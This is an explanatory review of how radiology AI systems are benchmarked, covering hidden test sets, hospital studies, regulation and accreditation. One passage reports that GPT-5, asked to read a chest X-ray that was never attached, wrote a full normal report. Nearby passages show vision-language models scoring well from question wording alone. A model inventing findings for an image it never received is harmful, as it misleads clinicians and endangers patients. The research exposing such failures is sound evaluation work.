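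Aidoc's software found 17 of the 24 haemorrhages that the first reader had missed. If the first reader had used the software, accepted every correct alarm and dismissed every false one, they would together have found 96% of all haemorrhages, about the same as the hospital's existing double reading. In practice a trainee would sometimes misjudge an alarm, so the real gain would be smaller.

The study probably overstates the sensitivity of both the readers and the products. Järlevi and colleagues counted 3,517 scans as negative without checking the images, because both readers and all three products had called them negative. If those scans included ten missed haemorrhages, Aidoc's sensitivity would fall from 90% to 85%, though the products would rank the same. The researchers also left out patients with brain tumours, although a hospital would have to deal with the false alarms they cause.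 Aidoc's software had marked 14 meningiomas, which are common and usually benign tumours, as bleeding, more than either rival had. The vendors received the scans and ran the software themselves, so the researchers had to trust them to return the results unaltered.

### Which findings recur

Models were weaker on abnormal and rare cases in both ReXrank and CXR-LT 2026, which used different tasks, images and scores. Report-writing models also tend to miss findings more often than they invent them. The four models that radiologists judged for Liu and colleagues omitted two to three times as many significant findings as they made up, and MAIRA-2 also omitted more than it invented on the IU X-ray studies. A doctor who checks an AI draft therefore has to look at the image for what is missing, which takes longer than deleting mistakes from the text.

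Performance also varied between hospitals or groups of patients in most of the tests that examined it. In the MAMA-MIA breast MRI challenge, 21 teams trained their models on American scans and were tested on European ones in the final. Garrucho and colleagues report large differences between the teams, and a trade-off between overall accuracy and consistent results across age, menopausal status and breast density.

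The evidence that AI can outperform radiologists is narrower. The two direct comparisons above in which AI did significantly better both involved lung nodules, one on CT and one on X-rays. Both compared the AI's AUC with the average reader's, on test sets where at least a third of cases were positive. In Stockholm, where only 4.5% of scans were positive, the best product found about as many haemorrhages as the first reader but raised nearly twice as many false alarms.

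Several of the most striking results each come from a single test. Aidoc's large lead over its two rivals was measured on scans from only one hospital. The claim that ten combined algorithms read mammograms about as well as a radiologist comes from one contest that used images from two sites. The radiologists' preference for UniRG-CXR comes from a study by its developer, and a larger panel chosen by someone else might reverse its narrow lead over GPT-5.

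## Does a good benchmark score show that a system is safe to use?

An independent test measures only how the software did on the test scans. In Stockholm, Aidoc's software found 90% of the haemorrhages on one hospital's head CT scans. Another hospital that bought the software because of this result would be assuming that its own scans are similar, that the company still sells the same version, that its radiologists will use the alerts well, and that patients will be better off.

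### From a score to a patient

| What the hospital assumes | How far a hidden test supports it | What other evidence the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| The score is accurate for the test cases | Strongly, if the set is large, the labels are sound and the developer has never seen the cases | A check that the system used the image |
| The test cases resemble the hospital's own | Partly, if many hospitals supplied cases and the organisers publish results for each | A test on the hospital's own recent scans |
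| The company still sells the tested version | Only if the organisers name the version | A record of versions, and a new test after each update |
| Radiologists use the output well | Not at all, if the system works alone | Studies of radiologists working with and without it |
| Patients benefit | Not at all | Prospective studies that follow treatment and outcomes |

Good benchmark performance often does not carry over to a particular hospital or clinic. The leading model on ReXrank came 20th at one of the sites that supplied cases. A system whose alarms are right 90% of the time on a test set where half the cases have the disease may be right only 8% of the time in a clinic where the disease is much rarer.

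The Stockholm results show how much the software's benefit depends on how radiologists use it. With perfect use of Aidoc's alarms, the first readers would have found 169 of the 176 haemorrhages instead of 152. But the software missed ten haemorrhages that they had found on their own. If they had accepted only eight of the 17 alarms that could have helped them, and overlooked eight of those ten haemorrhages because the software raised no alarm, they would have found 152. That is as many as without the software, even though its sensitivity is 90% in both cases.

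Better detection doesn't always help the patient. Software may move a haemorrhage to the top of the queue when no surgeon is free, or find a tiny blood clot that doctors would not treat. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* (Cairns, Riley and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 100 CE-marked imaging products that found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them and a tangible clinical impact for only 18.

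A poor score can be more conclusive than a good one, which only justifies the next, more expensive test. Two of the Stockholm products missed more than a third of the haemorrhages on ordinary emergency scans, and a hospital with similar patients can reject them without a clinical trial.

### Scoring well without the image

Software that receives only an image must use that image to answer, although it may rely on the wrong part of it, as Zech's pneumonia model did when it recognised the hospital. A vision-language model also receives a question, and can sometimes work out the answer from the question's wording alone.

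In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on picture quizzes from two medical journals. Each multiple-choice question pairs a short patient history with one or more images. On the *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. On the *JAMA* quiz, removing the images lowered its score only from 86.6% to 82.9%.

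This does not prove that GPT-5 ignored the images, since a good doctor could also answer some of these questions from the patient's history. Gu and colleagues therefore picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, while guessing would give 20%. It was clearly using the images, but it also had some other source of answers. It may have memorized some of the questions, many of which are public, or it may have used clues in the answer options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%. GPT-4o usually refused to answer without the images, as a doctor would want, so it scored only 3.4%.

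*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) found that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks, three of them medical, when the images were missing. This measure exaggerates the problem because it doesn't correct for lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scored 80% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep about 63% of its accuracy.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On ReXVQA's private test set, it outscored every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Although the test questions had stayed private, their wording and answer options apparently followed the same patterns as the public ones. Hiding a test set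 therefore does not prevent a model from exploiting such patterns.

The problem could also harm patients directly. When Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray without attaching one, it wrote a full report of a normal X-ray. If an upload failed in a hospital, a model could return a convincing report on an image it never received.

### Swapping the X-rays

Testing a model by removing the image also has a weakness, because the result depends on what the model answers by default. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, instead replaced each X-ray with another patient's and kept the question. They did this twice, once with an X-ray that had the opposite correct answer and once with an X-ray that had the same correct answer. A model that read X-rays perfectly would always change its answer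 in the first case and never in the second.

They asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a given finding. The table gives the accuracy of five vision-language models and one text-only model on the original questions, and the share of correct answers that changed after each swap.

| Model | Accuracy | Changed when the correct answer changed | Changed when the correct answer stayed the same |
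|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 69% | 54% | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65% | 48% | 26% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58% | 54% | 24% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (receives no image) | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 47% | 15% | 14% |

LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered "yes" regardless of which X-ray it received. Mistral's answers changed about as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have changed. The top three models used the X-rays, but they kept about half of their initially correct answers after those answers had become wrong.

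On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, the text-only model scored 92%, and a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In a separate set of 80 such cases, LLaVA-Med answered "yes" every time and beat all three radiologists, who scored between 59% and 81%. On a set of 200 cases, half of them without the finding, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and no system scored above 73%. A claim that a model beats radiologists therefore means little unless the test includes patients without the disease.

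Lotfinia and colleagues tested models that anyone can download, which may do worse than the leading commercial ones, but *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) found a similar weakness in stronger models. Misleading clinical text damaged their answers far more than a changed image did. With the image alone, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored only 0.67 and 0.68, when guessing would give 0.50. Newer models have since replaced both.

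### How organisers can check for it

Organisers who have a system's container can run these checks without the developer's help:

1. Run each system with the images missing and the question unchanged, and publish both scores. Organisers should not tell the model that the image is missing, because GPT-5.1 mostly scored lower when Asadi and colleagues did so, and the test would then understate the problem.
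2. Swap in images with the opposite answer, as Lotfinia and colleagues did. This requires labels but no extra reading by radiologists.
3. For every finding, include as many patients without it as with it, or report the average of sensitivity and specificity. A system that always gives the same answer then scores 50%.
4. Train a small text-only model on the public questions and test it on the hidden ones. If it does well, rewrite the questions.

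Organisers can build a benchmark on which models do poorly without the images. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, accuracy falls close to chance when the images are removed. Results on older tests vary widely. In *PathoJev* (2026), a study of models that read microscope slides, removing the images lowered one model's score by 36 points on one benchmark and by seven on another. On a third, with only 90 questions, the model scored slightly higher without the images.

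Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the competing models answers correctly without its image. This cut one medical benchmark from 2,000 questions to 514, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 65.5% to 41.1%. But if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions, so the method also deletes many sound questions. The remaining questions are disproportionately ones whose wording points to a wrong answer. On another benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions with the images, which is worse than guessing. Publishing scores with and without images is simpler and discards no questions.

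### Leaderboards and the reading room

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks* that public benchmarks let researchers compare methods fairly, but warn that narrow ones encourage developers to pursue a high rank over clinical benefit. For example, UniRG-CXR's developers trained it to do well on scores that ReXrank uses.

One reply is that developers will always optimise for some measure, and without a shared benchmark they would choose it themselves. Organisers can choose a better one. For example, RARE25 scored systems at a realistic prevalence, and the RSNA now gives prizes for efficient models.

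Lin and colleagues also object that most benchmarks test software alone on old cases. In practice, a radiologist also compares earlier scans, considers laboratory results and recommends what to do next. Even accurate software can slow this work if its output takes long to check. In the earlier example of a clinic with 99 false alarms per 1,000 patients, checking each one for a minute would take a radiologist more than an hour and a half. Lin and colleagues want researchers to time radiologists at work, simulate reading rooms, and compare having the software read first with having the radiologist read first.

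Studies of radiologists working with the software are worthwhile, but they need new radiologist time for every product and version, so organisers could not run them for dozens of entrants. Organisers could use a hidden test to select the few systems worth studying this way. In PI-CAI and LUNA25, radiologists and the software read the same cases separately, so the results do not show how the two work together.

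The article is an opinion piece that lists 22 improvements without ranking them, estimating their cost or setting a passing score. It defines a benchmark as a public dataset, although it warns that models may already have trained on public data. It recommends recording release dates and checking for contamination, but keeping the test set hidden would address this more directly.

### Testing at each hospital

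Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, argue that the accuracy of radiology AI depends on the hospital as well as the software. They compare this to antibiotic resistance, where hospitals keep a table of which drugs work against their own bacteria because another hospital's table could mislead them. They want radiology departments to keep a similar profile of each AI product, broken down by scanner, scanning protocol and patient group.

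One proposal is for a hospital to first test a product on its own representative scans. If the results are inadequate, it can adjust the threshold, where the vendor and the regulations allow this, or limit which patients the software is used for. A group of radiologists, physicists, computing staff and safety managers should then oversee monitoring for changes in the software, scanners or patients. Retraining the software would almost always need to involve the vendor and a regulator, because it changes a regulated device.

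The Leeds hospital has built a system for such tests. Staff copy scans from the hospital archive to a separate server and remove details that identify patients. They can then run products from different vendors on these scans without affecting patient care. Cairns and colleagues are introducing the monitoring part first for chest X-ray software. They say it will track how well each product agrees with radiologists over time, but they have not yet agreed on the scores a product must reach.

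Local tests and benchmarks each make up for weaknesses in the other. With 1,000 scans of patients without a disease, a hospital can measure a specificity of 90% to within about two points. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five points, it needs about 140 patients who have the disease. If one patient in a hundred has it, staff would have to label about 14,000 scans to find them. Many hospitals could therefore measure false alarms on their own, but would still need a shared set with extra diseased cases to measure how often a system misses rare diseases.

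A hospital can also make the same mistakes as benchmark organisers, such as choosing the product out of ten that scored best by luck on a small test, or assuming its radiologists' original reports are always correct.

### MIDRC and the device rules

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), which supplied the cases for the RSNA's chest X-ray benchmark, also keeps a hidden test set for regulatory use. The RSNA, the American College of Radiology and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine set up MIDRC in August 2020 for COVID-19 research, according to *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC*. MIDRC (2023) says it splits its images 80/20 between a public and a hidden set, and aims to make it easier for developers to validate AI for submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

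A developer brings MIDRC a finished algorithm with a stated task and patient population. According to MIDRC's slides, MIDRC runs it on suitable sequestered cases and sends the results to the developer and the FDA. The runner-up in one of MIDRC's challenges was due to rehearse the process with a mock FDA submission.

*MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* reports that MIDRC keeps a portion of each new group of cases hidden and balances the public and hidden parts so that their patients are demographically similar. This makes the hidden part representative of the collection, but both parts come from the same hospitals. A developer who trained on MIDRC's public images would be tested on new patients from hospitals already in the training data. The test is more demanding for a company that trained only on its own data.

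According to the *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD* by Innolitics, a consultancy that advises device companies, the FDA expects companies to test diagnostic software on independent data kept separate from the training data, and usually also to compare doctors' performance with and without the software. The company behind one product that detects problems in the aorta reported a sensitivity of 91.0% and a specificity of 89.6% on 5,000 images. Companies can also agree on future software changes with the FDA in advance, so the version a hospital uses may differ from the one the FDA first reviewed.

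The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a company to evaluate clinical data on its product for its claimed use, and to keep doing so after sale. For most diagnostic software, a certification organisation called a notified body reviews this evidence before the product gets its CE mark. A published independent test of the same product can be part of the evidence. American and European rules do not require a company to enter a shared benchmark, and they do not treat a high rank as sufficient for approval.

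The FDA has also received a proposal to exempt some radiology software from review before sale. NCHR, an American health research group, commented that many of the covered devices use fixed rules or thresholds rather than machine learning. If the FDA reviewed fewer products, hospitals would depend more on independent tests and their own checks.

### Accrediting the hospital

On 1 December 2026, the American College of Radiology announced what it calls the world's first accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. The programme will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). Assessors will examine how each facility chooses, installs, monitors and governs its AI, including whether it tests products locally and trains its staff.

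The programme assesses the facility, not the algorithm, so an accredited hospital could use a mediocre product, although its own tests should reveal the weakness. A hospital that never checks its product could also be using an accurate one.

The programme builds on guidance that the American College of Radiology approved earlier in the year with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Under the guidance, facilities should keep a list of every AI tool and its version, test each one before use, and decide in advance when to stop using it (American College of Radiology, 2026). These steps address two of the questions that a benchmark leaves open, namely whether the hospital's scans resemble the test cases and whether the hospital is using the version that was benchmarked.

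The college also runs Assess-AI, a registry that compares the software's output with the radiologist's report at each hospital and lets hospitals compare themselves with national figures. A language model extracts the findings from the reports. The registry measures agreement with radiologists, not correctness, so a haemorrhage that both the software and the radiologist miss counts as agreement. Radiologists may also be more likely to repeat the software's answer if they have seen it.

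### Rankings in marketing

Companies cite independent tests selectively. Harrison.ai's press release on the 2025 Healthcare AI Challenge announced "breakthrough results", although the judges had accepted fewer of its model's reports than of the radiologists' reports. Oxipit's summary of the Dutch lung nodule study gave scores for only four of the seven products, one of them its own. Asadi and colleagues note that developers of general-purpose models also use benchmark accuracy to advertise their models' visual abilities.

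Claims about benchmark results can be accurate and still mislead a buyer. A hospital should ask which version of the system the organisers tested, when, on what patients and against which rivals, and whether the lead was larger than chance could explain. If the benchmark's rules let companies withhold poor results, the hospital should also ask which other benchmarks the company entered.

### Should shared benchmarks count towards approval?

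The argument for counting benchmark scores as evidence is that companies now choose the cases for their own tests, so regulators and hospitals cannot easily compare products. Regulatory clearance did not reveal the large gap in sensitivity between the three Stockholm products, but a shared hidden test set with 100 haemorrhages could have done so before any hospital bought them. It could also spare small companies the cost of collecting their own test sets. Karpurapu and colleagues want an independent body, possibly the FDA itself, to run such tests.

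One reason not to rely on benchmark scores, Awais and Rehman argue, is that performance depends on the hospital. The mammography systems that did well on hidden American and Swedish images did much worse in Los Angeles, so approving them based on those images would have given false reassurance. A fixed pass mark would also give every company a strong reason to tune its software to the test, and FDA scientists have shown that repeated use of a test set leads to overfitting.

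Requiring only local or prospective evidence also has drawbacks. Prospective studies provide the best evidence of benefit to patients, but a company may have replaced the software before a long study ends. Small hospitals also cannot collect enough rare cases to test sensitivity themselves.

A reasonable compromise is to let a shared hidden test replace some of the testing companies do on their own cases, while still requiring studies with doctors and a local check before use. The organisers would have to be independent of the companies, renew the cases and state which software version they tested. How much further evidence a regulator should demand depends on what the software does. If it only reorders the reading queue, a radiologist still reads every scan, although a wrongly ranked emergency may wait longer. If it reports X-rays as normal without a radiologist, a cancer it misses may go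 unseen, so regulators should require prospective evidence before approving it.
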